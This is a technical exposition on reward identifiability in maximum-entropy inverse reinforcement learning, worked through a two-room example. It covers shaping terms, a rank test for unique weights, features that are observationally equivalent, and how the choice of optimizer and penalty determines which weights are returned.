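The probability of heading for y depends on the weights only through z = θ₁/2 + θ₂, and the dual loss is 2 log(1 + exp(z)) − 1.2449z. Any two weight vectors with the same z have the same loss, so the loss reaches its minimum along a line of weight vectors.

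| θ₁, θ₂ | Reward | z | Probability of heading for y | Dual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 1.326 |
| 0, 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 1.326 |
| 2, −0.5 | (0, −0.5, 1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 1.326 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.8176 | 1.535 |

The weights in the first three rows lie on the line of minima. Demonstrations cannot distinguish the two features because both record the same events, one step apart. An agent that heads for y now is in y at the next step. The demonstrated feature expectations are 0.6225 and 1.2449, and their ratio is exactly the discount factor, 0.5. More demonstrations would make these two estimates more precise but would not single out one weight vector.

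### Uniqueness as an intersection

We can also reach the result without calculus if some reward in the feature span induces the demonstrator's policy. The rewards that induce this policy are that reward plus any shaping term, and the method can return only rewards in the feature span. The rewards that fit the behaviour and that the features can express are therefore the intersection of these two sets. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a finite horizon (Theorems 16 and 17), and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove it for an infinite discounted horizon.

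If r is a reward in this intersection and u is a shaping term, then r + u is also in the intersection exactly when u is in the feature span. So when every state is reachable, the fitted reward is unique exactly when the feature span and the shaping subspace U share only the zero reward. In the two-room example, the reward space has four dimensions, and the rewards that fit the demonstrator form a plane parallel to U. The line of rewards (0, 0, θ, θ) meets this plane at one point. Adding the feature "next room is y" expands the line into a plane, which meets the plane of fitting rewards along a line.

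The intersection is easier to picture, but the Hessian argument covers more cases. If no reward in the span induces the demonstrator's policy, the intersection is empty and gives no information about the fitted weights. The dual loss has the same curvature as before, so it can still have exactly one minimum.

Uniqueness is therefore sometimes possible, contrary to a general claim in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020). The paper argues that no unique weight vector corresponds to a given soft-optimal policy, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex but not strictly convex. The function is indeed not strictly convex, but this doesn't rule out uniqueness, because the only direction in which it doesn't curve is the one that raises all its inputs by the same amount. A change in the weights therefore leaves the loss flat only if it raises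 the soft Q-values of all the actions equally in every reachable state. This is the kernel condition again, and the single feature "is in y" doesn't meet it.

### A test that needs no demonstrations

F_D drops out at the first step of the derivation, so the demonstrations cannot affect whether two weight vectors tie for the minimum, though they do affect where the minimum is and whether there is one. An analyst can therefore find out whether the weights will be unique before collecting any data.

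The test is a matter of linear algebra. Write each feature as a column of numbers, one for each state-action pair. Next to these d columns, put one column for each of the n states, containing the shaping term with ψ = 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of columns that are independent, in the sense that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If every state is reachable, the weights are unique, given that a minimum exists, exactly when

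rank [features, shaping terms] = d + n

The n shaping columns are always linearly independent. If some ψ gave a shaping term of zero, then ψ(s) would equal γ E[ψ(s′)] in every state, so the largest absolute value of ψ would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, ψ must be zero. The rank can therefore be too low only if the features are linearly dependent or some combination of them is a shaping term. If some states are unreachable, we leave out their rows and shaping columns and count only the reachable states.

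In the two rooms, the four columns are (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1). The last column equals the first minus half the second, so the rank is 3 instead of 4 and the test fails. Removing "next room is y" leaves three independent columns, so the test passes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) propose a test of this kind for agents that also face safety constraints, adding the constraint costs as extra columns. Their test checks whether the reward is unique, so a set of features can pass even if it contains duplicates. In their 36-cell grid, a set with one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells passes, but a set with one feature for each of the 36 cells fails.

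They point out that the test requires the transition probabilities. An analyst who can only simulate the environment can use the Hessian instead. Its kernel is the same at every θ, so we can compute it at θ = 0, where the reward is zero and the soft-optimal policy picks every action with equal probability. Villin and colleagues do this once at the start of their algorithm. In the two rooms with both features, the Hessian at θ = 0 is 0.5 × ((0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 1)). This is slightly larger than at the solution, but the direction (1, −0.5) is still flat.

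### Most small feature sets pass

The rank of a matrix can't exceed its number of rows. With n states and k actions there are nk rows, so the test requires d + n ≤ nk, or

d ≤ n(k − 1)

This equals the number of free action probabilities that Cao and colleagues counted. No method can uniquely determine more weights from behaviour than there are free action probabilities. The limit is two weights in the two rooms and 108 in a grid with 36 cells and four actions.

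A set of features can be within the limit and still not give unique weights. The features "being in x" and "being in y" are within the limit for the two rooms, but their sum is 1 everywhere, and a constant reward is a shaping term. The 36 cell features in the grid fail for the same reason. A constant sum can be harder to spot in other features. Shehab and colleagues, for example, use the distances, in grid steps, to a burger joint and to a vehicle charging station. If these landmarks were in opposite corners of a rectangular grid, the two distances would add up to the same number in every cell.

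These failures come from regularities in how people choose features. Suppose we instead fill the feature columns with random numbers, for example by drawing every entry independently from a bell curve. We start with the shaping subspace, which has n dimensions, and add the random features one at a time. While the space built so far has fewer than nk dimensions, it has zero volume in the space of all rewards, like a plane in a room. The next feature has probability zero of landing in it, so it adds a new dimension. After d features the rank is n + d, until it reaches nk. **A set of n(k − 1) or fewer random features therefore passes the test with probability one.** A larger set always fails, because the rank cannot exceed nk.

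So an analyst could describe the two rooms with one or two columns of random numbers, fit the weights to the demonstrator and get exactly one answer. That answer would be as unique as θ = 1, even though the features have no connection with what the demonstrator wants. We should expect a unique answer from any small set of features that avoids a few special patterns, so uniqueness alone is very weak evidence that the learned reward is the right one.

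### Directions that are almost flat

Even when the test shows that there is exactly one best weight vector, the loss can be nearly flat in some direction. Suppose v generates a shaping term plus a small remainder. The shaping term adds nothing to any action's advantage, so only the remainder contributes to v · A(s, a). The curvature along v is the sum of the squares of these small numbers, so halving the remainder divides the curvature by four. The Hessian then has a very small eigenvalue. The loss still has a single lowest point, but a little noise in the demonstrated feature expectation can move that point a long way. Villin and colleagues note that the larger the curvature in a direction, the fewer demonstrations are needed to estimate the reward along it.

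Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) make this precise. They bound the squared error in the weights after multiplying it by the curvature in each direction, and this weighted error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. To bound the ordinary squared error we have to divide by the smallest eigenvalue, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the valley becomes flatter. The number of demonstrations required before the bound applies also grows. (Eigenvalues depend on units as well. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its feature a thousand times smaller and the curvature along its weight a million times smaller, so it makes sense to put features on similar scales first.)

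We can see the effect in the two rooms by adding 0.1 to the feature "next room is y" whenever the agent changes rooms, which makes the feature (0, 1.1, 1, 0.1). This feature and "being in y" together now pass the rank test, and the true weights (1, 0) are the only minimum. But the weight direction (1, −0.5) gives the reward (0, −0.55, 0.5, 0.95), which is within 0.05 of a shaping term in every entry. The Hessian at the solution has eigenvalues 0.615 and 0.00077.

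Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour quote the standard large-sample formula for the error in the weights, which combines the Hessian with the variability of the features across demonstrations. Applying it to 100 long demonstrations in the two rooms gives the following standard errors:

| Features | Error in the weight on "being in y" (true value 1) | Error in the probability of leaving x |
|---|---|---|
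| "Being in y" only | 0.24 | 2.8 percentage points |
| "Being in y" and the altered "next room is y" | 2.2 | 3.7 percentage points |

With the second feature, the analyst cannot even be confident that the demonstrator likes being in y. Recovering the original precision would take about 80 times as many demonstrations. The predicted behaviour is only slightly less accurate, because most of the error in the weights lies along the direction that hardly affects what the agent does.

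## Can different features give different unique rewards for the same behaviour?

Yes, the two-room example shows that they can. Suppose two analysts watch the same demonstrator and know the same transition probabilities and discount factor. One uses only the feature "being in y". The other uses only "next room is y", which is 1 for any action that ends in y, including staying there. Each analyst gets exactly one best weight, although using both features together gave a line of best weights.

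With "being in y", the dual loss has its only minimum at θ = 1, as before. With "next room is y", the agent gets θ for heading for y and nothing for heading for x, whichever room it is in. Both rooms therefore have the same soft value, and the soft Q-value of heading for y is θ higher than that of heading for x. The dual loss is 2 log(1 + exp(θ)) − 1.2449θ, and its gradient, 2/(1 + exp(−θ)) − 1.2449, is zero only at θ = 0.5.

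| | "Being in y" | "Next room is y" |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fitted reward | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Dual loss at the minimum | 1.326 | 1.326 |
| Curvature at the minimum | 0.1175 | 0.4700 |
| Probability of heading for y | 62.2% | 62.2% |

Both losses are strictly convex, so each analyst can prove that their answer is the only one for their chosen features, and both fits reproduce the demonstrator exactly. We can call (0, 0, 1, 1) the presence reward, because it rewards each step spent in y, and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) the arrival reward, because it rewards each action that ends there. The presence reward minus the arrival reward is (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1), which is the shaping term with ψ = 1 in y and 0 elsewhere. The two rewards are therefore observationally equivalent.

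### Where the two answers come apart

The two rewards lead to different behaviour if the discount factor changes. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent becomes more patient. The agent receives the presence reward one step after heading for y, so the advantage of heading there rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent now does so 71.1% of the time. It receives the arrival reward immediately, so the change has no effect and the agent still heads for y 62.2% of the time.

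Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.5 but someone swaps the effects of the two actions in x, so that "stay" takes the agent to y and "go" keeps it in x. Under the presence reward, the agent still moves from x to y 62.2% of the time. Under the arrival reward, the prediction depends on how the analyst stored the reward. A table of states and actions still gives 0.5 for (x, go), although that action no longer leads to y. The agent therefore picks "go" 62.2% of the time and moves to y only 37.8% of the time. If the analyst instead stored the rule "0.5 if the next room is y" and recomputed the table after the swap, the agent would again move to y 62.2% of the time.

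Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaped rewards may fail under this kind of change in dynamics. Their method trains a reward together with a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from imitations. In its simplest form, the method learns the log probability of each of the expert's actions as the reward. They call this reward heavily "entangled" because it scores each action by what the expert did in the training environment. The arrival reward is of this kind, since adding 0.974 to each of the demonstrator's log probabilities, (−0.974, −0.474, −0.474, −0.974), gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). An agent that follows this table in the altered room keeps choosing "go" because the demonstrator chose it, even though "go" no longer leads anywhere.

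*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical example of such a prediction, the effect of a Tobin tax, which is a tax on financial transactions. Knowing how investors trade today is not enough to predict this effect, because it depends on why they trade.

### Altering features without changing the fit

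The two analysts' disagreement is not a peculiarity of two rooms. Take any set of features that passes the uniqueness test and assume, for simplicity, that every state is reachable. **If we add an arbitrary shaping term to each feature, the new features give the same policy at every weight vector and pass the same uniqueness test.**

To prove it, let the original features be f₁, …, f_d, and add a shaping term uᵢ, built from some function ψᵢ, to each fᵢ. At weights θ, the reward changes by θ₁u₁ + … + θ_d u_d. A weighted sum of shaping terms is a shaping term, so the soft-optimal policy does not change.

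The change adds combinations of the shaping columns to the feature columns in the matrix used for the uniqueness test. This never alters the matrix's rank, so if the old features pass the test, the new ones do too.

The dual loss doesn't change either. The soft value of the starting state rises by θ₁ψ₁(s₀) + … + θ_dψ_d(s₀). Because the sum telescopes, the demonstrated expectation of each feature i rises by ψᵢ(s₀), and the two changes cancel in the loss. The old and new features therefore have the same loss at every θ, with the same minimum and Hessian. An analyst can't tell from the fit, the curvature or the size of the weights that anyone has altered the features.

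More demonstrations would not show which set of features can express the true reward. For each θ, both sets give the same policy, so they assign the same probability to every possible set of demonstrations. If transitions are random, the estimates from a finite sample can differ slightly, because the total of a shaping term then depends partly on chance. That difference is noise, so it doesn't help answer this question either.

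Each ψᵢ consists of n numbers, one per state, so d features can be altered in d × n independent ways without affecting the fit. With 20 features in a 36-cell grid, that makes 720 free numbers. These alterations also cover every way in which two spans can be indistinguishable. If two spans both pass the test and can produce exactly the same policies, then each feature of one induces the same policy as some member of the other span, and differs from that member by a shaping term.

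Almost any reward that fits the behaviour can therefore be the unique answer if the analyst uses it as the single feature. The best weight is then 1, and it is unique unless the feature is a shaping term, which happens only if the demonstrator chooses every action with equal probability. The table shows four features that work this way for the two rooms. Each of the last three is the presence reward minus some multiple of (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1).

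| The only feature | What it rewards | Best weight | Heads for y, γ = 0.5 | Heads for y, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Being in y | 1 | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | Ending a step in y | 1 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | Entering y, with a penalty for leaving | 1 | 62.2% | 52.5% |
| (0, 1.5, −0.5, −2) | Entering y, with a penalty for being there | 1 | 62.2% | 42.6% |

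The data don't even determine whether the agent likes or dislikes being in y. Under the reward in the last row, the agent loses reward on every step in y and goes there only for the bonus on entry. If it becomes more patient, it starts to avoid y. This weight is as unique as the others, and the data support it equally well.

Fu and colleagues write that inverse reinforcement learning cannot distinguish between shaped rewards "unless the class of learnable reward functions is restricted". This is correct if it means that a restriction can leave only one candidate. But the analyst rules out the others before looking at any data, so the restriction does not make it easier to distinguish between the candidates using the demonstrations.

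### What all these features agree on

The policy is the same whichever of these spans the analyst chose, and so is the soft advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a|s). Kang makes the same point about Fu and colleagues' method, saying that all rewards that differ by shaping have the same soft advantage, so learning the advantage cannot distinguish between them. In all four rows of the table, heading for y has a soft Q-value 0.5 higher than heading for x when γ is 0.5.

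The spans also agree about policies that nobody has demonstrated, because a shaping term shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove the finite-horizon version.)

For example, if the demonstrator and an agent that never leaves y both start in y, their expected returns are 1.6225 and 2 under the presence reward, and 0.6225 and 1 under the arrival reward. The agent that never leaves y is ahead by 0.3775 in both cases. An analyst can use either reward to find which of several policies the demonstrator would prefer in the same rooms and with the same discount factor.

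This agreement covers only comparisons from the same starting state. Under the presence reward, the soft values of x and y are 1.948 and 2.948, so the agent would give up to 1 unit of reward to start in y instead of x. Under the arrival reward, both values are 1.948, so the agent would give up nothing. The demonstrator never faces this choice, because it can change rooms only through its actions.

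Rewards that give the same policy can still rank individual trajectories differently when transitions are random. If transitions are deterministic, a shaping term adds ψ(s₀) to every trajectory from s₀, so all the equivalent rewards rank those trajectories in the same way. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves the converse for a finite horizon and a single starting state: behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a shared constant. In the paper's counterexample for random transitions, every action takes the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random. One reward is the same everywhere and another is 10 higher in one special state. The agent acts randomly under both because its actions don't affect where it goes, but only the second reward favours trajectories that pass through the special state.

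### Features as knowledge

There is still a good argument for relying on features, because people often know something about what an agent could care about before they see it act. An analyst studying couriers might know that they are paid per parcel and buy their own fuel, and it would be strange to ignore this. Shehab and colleagues present features as prior knowledge that narrows down the set of possible rewards.

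If the feature span contains the true reward and no shaping term except zero, no other reward in the span fits the behaviour. With enough data, the analyst therefore recovers the true reward exactly and can use it to predict the agent's behaviour correctly in any new environment where the agent's reward stays the same.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) compared two sets of features on a 36-cell grid. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and the expert also had to obey safety constraints on how often it entered certain cells. They learned a reward from the expert's exact occupancy measure and then tested it with the constraints removed. With one feature per boundary cell, the new policy's occupancy measure differed from the expert's by a total of 0.00000013. With one feature for each of the 36 cells, the difference was 0.021. The larger set could also express the costs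 of the constraints, so the method could not distinguish between cells the expert avoided because of low reward and cells it avoided because of a constraint.

The smaller set did so well because it contained the true reward, which the experimenters knew because they had chosen it. If they had added an arbitrary shaping term to each of the 20 boundary features, the fit in the original grid would have been just as good and the weights just as unique. The learned reward would generally have been wrong, and they could not have detected this from any result in the original grid.

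This dependence can be easy to miss in the theory behind the experiment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if a feature set passes their rank test, the method recovers "the expert's reward". They assume that the expert is optimal for some reward in the span of those features, and the theorem recovers that reward. The presence reward and the arrival reward each meet this condition in their own span, so the theorem applies to both analysts.

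The same is true of their result on transfer. They show that learned rewards generalise to all nearby transition probabilities, and to any level of the safety constraints, only if the method determines the reward up to a constant. By their definition, learned rewards generalise if they all lead to the same behaviour in the new environment. A method that returns a single reward always meets this definition, because there is no other reward to compare it with. Both analysts' methods meet it, but the analysts still make different predictions about the room with the swapped actions.

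Exact recovery therefore requires that the span contain no shaping terms and that it contain the true reward. The analyst can check the first condition with linear algebra. Behaviour can sometimes refute the second, if no reward in the span fits, but it can't confirm it, because an altered span would fit equally well. Evidence for the second condition has to come from elsewhere, such as the courier's contract.

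Rolland and colleagues point out that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify, and easier to interpret because each weight belongs to a specific feature. The first point is true of the test, since removing a feature can only remove flat directions. But removing a feature also makes it less likely that the true reward is in the span. A single feature nearly always passes, and it is also the strongest claim an analyst can make about what the agent wants. (Economists often make a different kind of restriction, by setting the reward of one action to zero.)

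It is reasonable to reject altered features for looking contrived in the last row of the table, where the agent dislikes being in y but gets a bonus for entering it, but not in the first two rows. The shaping term (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1) contains the discount factor and depends on where each action leads, and it would be a strange coincidence if an agent's tastes had exactly this form. In the first two rows, however, "being in y" and "next room is y" are both simple descriptions that don't mention the discount factor, and a programmer could easily write either one.

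### Features that depend only on the state

The most common restriction of this kind is to use state-only features, which depend on the current state but not on the action. For example, we might assume that a robot's reward depends on its position but not on which motor command it sends. Under the right conditions, state-only features exclude every shaping term except constants, which are harmless because they add the same amount to every reward.

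To find these conditions, look again at the formula for a shaping term, ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)]. Only the second part can depend on the action. The term is therefore state-only exactly when, in each state, every action leads to the same expected ψ. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Then the condition is

(T_a − T_b)ψ = 0 for every pair of actions a and b

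A constant ψ always satisfies this condition, because the rows of each transition matrix sum to 1. To test whether any other ψ does, we can take one action's transition matrix, subtract each of the other actions' matrices from it, and stack the differences vertically. With |S| states, the stacked matrix has rank at most |S| − 1. If its rank is exactly |S| − 1, only constant ψ satisfy the condition, so the only state-only shaping terms are constants.

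If the rank is lower, some ψ that varies between states also satisfies the condition, and its shaping term varies between states too. (If the term equalled a constant c everywhere, ψ − c/(1 − γ) would have a shaping term of zero, which is possible only if ψ is constant.) So if some state-only reward fits the behaviour, the behaviour determines that reward up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank |S| − 1. Cao and colleagues proved an equivalent condition, and Rolland and colleagues restated it in terms of rank.

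In the two rooms, the transition matrix for "stay" has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the one for "go" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One row is minus the other, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1. An analyst whose only feature is "being in y" gets a weight of 1 and therefore the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), while an analyst whose only feature is "being in x" gets a weight of −1 and the reward (−1, −1, 0, 0). These rewards differ by 1 in every entry, so they give the same predictions under any discount factor and any transition probabilities.

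Fu and colleagues give a condition that is easier to picture, called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either in one step from the same state, and decomposability requires chains of these links to connect all the states. The two rooms meet this condition because the agent can go to either from x. Decomposability isn't always enough. In Kim and colleagues' random world, every state is linked to every other, but all the actions have the same transition matrix, so the stack of differences has rank zero. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is the right condition if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many genuinely different actions as possible next states. Gleave and Toyer caution that many environments are random or lack the required links.

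When the rank is high enough and the true reward is state-only, the restriction can work well. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for any action taken in one state. Random transition matrices give the stack its full rank of 15 with probability one, and they report recovering the true reward. They also found that state-only rewards still led to good behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

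The condition fails if part of the state is outside the agent's control. Suppose we add weather to the two rooms, so that each is either wet or dry, and tomorrow's weather depends on today's but not on what the agent does. There are now four states, but the stack has rank 2 instead of the required 3. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it likes rain, because nothing it does affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues show that a variable of this kind always prevents recovery of the reward up to a constant, and they note that such variables are common in economics, such as stock market fluctuations and customer demand. The ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't do anything about the rain, but it would matter if the agent could, for example, use an umbrella.

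### Which state?

State-only features also leave a choice that is easy to overlook. A reward can depend on the state where the agent is or on the state where it arrives, and many people would describe both as rewards for states. Suppose an agent earns φ(s′) for arriving in state s′. Taking ψ = −φ/γ gives

E[φ(s′)] = φ(s)/γ + (ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)])

so a reward of φ on arrival is observationally equivalent to a reward of φ/γ for being in the state. This holds in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities. The two analysts at the start of this section are an example, because 0.5 for arriving in y divided by a discount factor of 0.5 is 1 for being there.

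The equivalence also weakens one of the arguments for state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues state that if a learned reward leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics, it must depend only on the current state. This is true if the true reward is state-only and the learned reward is a table of states and actions. If actions had no effect, the agent would have no reason to prefer any action under the true reward, so the learned reward could not favour one either. But their theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it fails for these. If the true reward is r(s), then γr(s′) depends on the next state but still gives the right policy under all dynamics with the same discount factor.

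If the analyst stores the arrival reward as a rule rather than a table, changing the transition probabilities therefore cannot show whether an agent cares about being in a state or arriving in it, but changing the discount factor can. For patient agents the two weights differ only slightly, by about 1% when γ is 0.99, but the predictions still diverge if the discount factor changes a lot.

Behaviour can provide some evidence for a restriction. If rewards in the two rooms are state-only, the agent must leave x exactly as often as it stays in y, because in both rooms it is only choosing which room to be in next. The demonstrator does each 62.2% of the time, so it meets this condition. The settler from the earlier example leaves x 49.7% of the time and stays in y 90% of the time, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour. An arbitrary reward would probably have failed this check, so the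 demonstrator's equal rates are evidence for the state-only hypothesis. They are equally good evidence that the agent cares only about where it arrives, since arrival-only rewards produce exactly the same set of policies as state-only rewards.

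## What does an algorithm return when there is no unique minimum?

The rank test shows whether the dual loss can have more than one minimum. An algorithm returns weights whether or not there is a unique minimum. If the loss has no minimum, or a line of minima, the weights depend on choices such as the number of steps, the starting point or the units of a feature, which few analysts would think of as assumptions.

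### Weights that grow forever

Suppose that in every demonstration the agent heads for y at every step. The demonstrated feature expectation of "being in y" is then 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and the dual loss is

L(θ) = 2 log(1 + exp(θ/2)) − θ = 2 log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

This approaches zero as θ grows but never reaches it. No finite reward makes a soft-optimal agent perfectly consistent, so a larger reward always lowers the loss. Descent with a step size of 1 reaches about θ = 12 after a thousand steps and about θ = 26 after a million. The extra growth hardly changes the policy, since the model already heads for y 99.8% of the time at θ = 12, but it means that the size of the weight mostly reflects how long the program ran.

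The general condition involves the attainable set, which contains the feature expectations of all possible policies. With the single feature "being in y", it is the interval from 0 to 1. **The dual loss has a minimum exactly when the demonstrated feature expectation lies in the relative interior of the attainable set**, meaning inside the set and not on its edge. (The word "relative" covers sets that are thinner than the space around them. For a line segment in a plane, the edge is just the two endpoints.)

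The loss L(θ) is the largest value of H(π) + θ · (F(π) − F_D) over all policies, and the causal entropy H(π) is never negative. If F_D is in the relative interior of the attainable set, then in every direction in which that set has width, some policy goes beyond F_D by at least a fixed distance ε. For θ in any of these directions, the loss is at least ε times the length of θ, so it eventually rises. The loss is constant in the remaining directions, so it has a minimum.

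If F_D is on the edge, there is a direction v for which v · F(π) is at most v · F_D for every policy π, and strictly less for some. A soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability, including the actions that lower v · F(π), so v · F(π_θ) is always less than v · F_D. The slope of the loss along v is v · F(π_θ) − v · F_D, which is negative at every θ, so the loss has no minimum.

Demonstrators who make no mistakes cause this problem. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) points out that a policy that maximises a linear reward has feature expectations on the boundary of the attainable set, and that the reward weights are perpendicular to the boundary at that point. Such demonstrations can therefore indicate a direction for the weights but not their length.

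Rare events have a similar effect. If an analyst includes a feature for falling into a pit and no demonstration contains a fall, the feature's demonstrated expectation is 0, the lowest any policy can have. The weight on the pit therefore decreases without bound, even if the demonstrator only mildly disliked the pit and the sample was small.

### Drifting along a shaping direction

The weights can also grow without bound when the demonstrator is far from perfect. This happens if transitions are random and some weight direction v produces a shaping term u(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)].

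Moving a distance c along v raises the soft value of each state by cψ(s), so the first part of the dual loss rises by c times the model's average of ψ at the start. The second part subtracts c times the total of u in the demonstrations. On a single trajectory, the total is

Σₜ γᵗ u(sₜ, aₜ) = ψ(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (ψ(sₜ₊₁) − E[ψ(sₜ₊₁)])

where the expectation is taken given the state and action at step t. The first term on the right is what remains after the usual telescoping. The bracket is the surprise in ψ, or how much better or worse the next state was than expected. Putting the two parts together gives the slope of the sample loss along v:

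slope = model mean of ψ(s₀) − sample mean of ψ(s₀) − sample mean of Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ (ψ(sₜ₊₁) − E[ψ(sₜ₊₁)])

The slope does not depend on the weights θ, so the loss is a straight line along v. The slope is zero with unlimited data but almost never zero in a finite sample, where the loss then falls without limit in one direction or the other.

For example, suppose the floor of the two rooms is slippery, so that each action takes the agent to the intended room only 80% of the time. The analyst uses the features "being in y" and "chance that the next room is y", which is now (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). The weight direction (1, −0.5) gives the reward (−0.1, −0.4, 0.6, 0.9), which is the shaping term with ψ = 1 in y. Each surprise has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whatever the agent does, so the slope has a standard deviation of 0.23 from one long demonstration and 0.023 from 100. At a slope of 0.023, a thousand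 descent steps of size 1 move the first weight by about 18 and the second by about 9 in the opposite direction. This movement doesn't change the fitted policy, and a new batch of demonstrations could reverse it.

The existence condition applies here too. A shaping term has the same expected total under every policy, so the attainable set is a line segment in the plane of the two feature expectations. Sampling noise moves the sample average off that line, and therefore out of the set.

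The likelihood stays flat along the same direction because it depends only on the policy. The negative log-likelihood is the sample dual loss plus the sampled surprises in the soft value, and a move along v changes these two terms by equal and opposite amounts. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that likelihood and maximum entropy are dual problems for a discounted infinite horizon, but its likelihood averages over everything the expert might do, so the surprises have mean zero.

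Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) describe how to remove the flat directions by projecting the weights onto the directions in which the loss curves. A simpler fix also works in this example. If the analyst records the room the agent arrived in, instead of the chance of arriving in y, the sample total telescopes exactly and the slope is zero. This works only for features that can be written in terms of the next state.

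### The answer nearest the starting point

When the floor isn't slippery and the demonstrated feature expectations are exact, every weight vector on the line θ₁/2 + θ₂ = 0.5 is a minimum with the features "being in y" and "next room is y".

The gradient, F(π_θ) − F_D, has no component along the flat direction (1, −0.5), because the model and the demonstrator have the same expected total of the shaping term. The loop that Gleave and Toyer describe changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient at each step, so the weights move at right angles to the line of minima. Descent therefore returns the point on that line nearest to the starting weights.

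When the algorithm starts from zero, it returns the minimum-norm solution, which is the minimum with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this example the weights are (0.2, 0.4), which give the reward (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2). These weights would mean that the agent gets 0.2 for each step spent in y and 0.4 for each action that ends there. The demonstrations contain no evidence for these weights over any others on the line.

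The answer also depends on units. If each step lasts ten minutes and the analyst records minutes spent in y instead of steps, the first feature becomes 10 instead of 1. A weight a tenth as large then has the same effect, so using this feature adds less to the sum of squares. The minimum-norm solution, converted back to the original units, is (0.96, 0.02).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) uses exponentiated gradient descent for the maximum entropy dual. In its simplest form, this method multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient, instead of adding a term to the weight. It stops at yet another point. The last column of the table shows how often the agent would head for y under each reward if the discount factor rose to 0.9.

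| Method | Weights in the original units | Heads for y, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent from (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 64.1% |
| Plain descent from (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 67.7% |
| Plain descent from (0, 0), being in y recorded as 10 | (0.96, 0.02) | 70.8% |
| Plain descent from (0, 0), being in y recorded as 0.1 | (0.002, 0.499) | 62.3% |
| Exponentiated descent from (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 66.8% |

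All five fit the demonstrations perfectly. An analyst who always starts from zero and uses the same units will get the same weights, and could easily conclude that the data determine them. Rescaling every feature to have the same spread removes the dependence on units, but there is no reason to think the demonstrator's preferences follow that scale.

### Penalties and bounds

A common remedy is to add a penalty for large weights, such as the ridge penalty, which is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty curves upward in every direction and eventually outgrows any linear function, so the penalised loss has exactly one minimum, whatever the features and the data.

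With both features and λ = 0.1, the minimum in the two rooms is at about (0.17, 0.34), and the model's probability of heading for y is 60.5% instead of 62.2%. As λ shrinks, the fit improves and the weights approach (0.2, 0.4), the solution that descent from zero returns without a penalty. The ridge solution therefore depends on units in the same way.

If the demonstrator always heads for y, the single weight is about 5.6 with λ = 0.01 and 9.3 with λ = 0.001. A larger weight always fits the data better, so the weight returned depends on the penalty. On the slippery floor, a slope of 0.023 and a penalty of λ = 0.001 shift the first weight by about 18, because a weak penalty lets a small sampling error produce a large weight. Collecting more demonstrations with λ fixed reduces this error.

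The lasso penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. As λ shrinks, the lasso solution in the two rooms approaches (0, 0.5), the arrival reward. If the analyst records being in y as 10, the solution instead approaches the presence reward, which is (1, 0) in the original units, so the explanation of the behaviour depends on the choice of units.

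Lasso doesn't guarantee a unique minimum. If the analyst records being in y as 2, the two features have equal effects per unit of weight, and a segment of weight vectors ties for the minimum. Lasso also doesn't always stop the drift on the slippery floor, because its penalty grows linearly and must rise faster than the loss falls. For a slope of 0.023 along (1, −0.5), λ must be above about 0.015. Lasso is equivalent to letting each feature expectation miss its target by up to λ, and if λ is too small, no policy comes that close.

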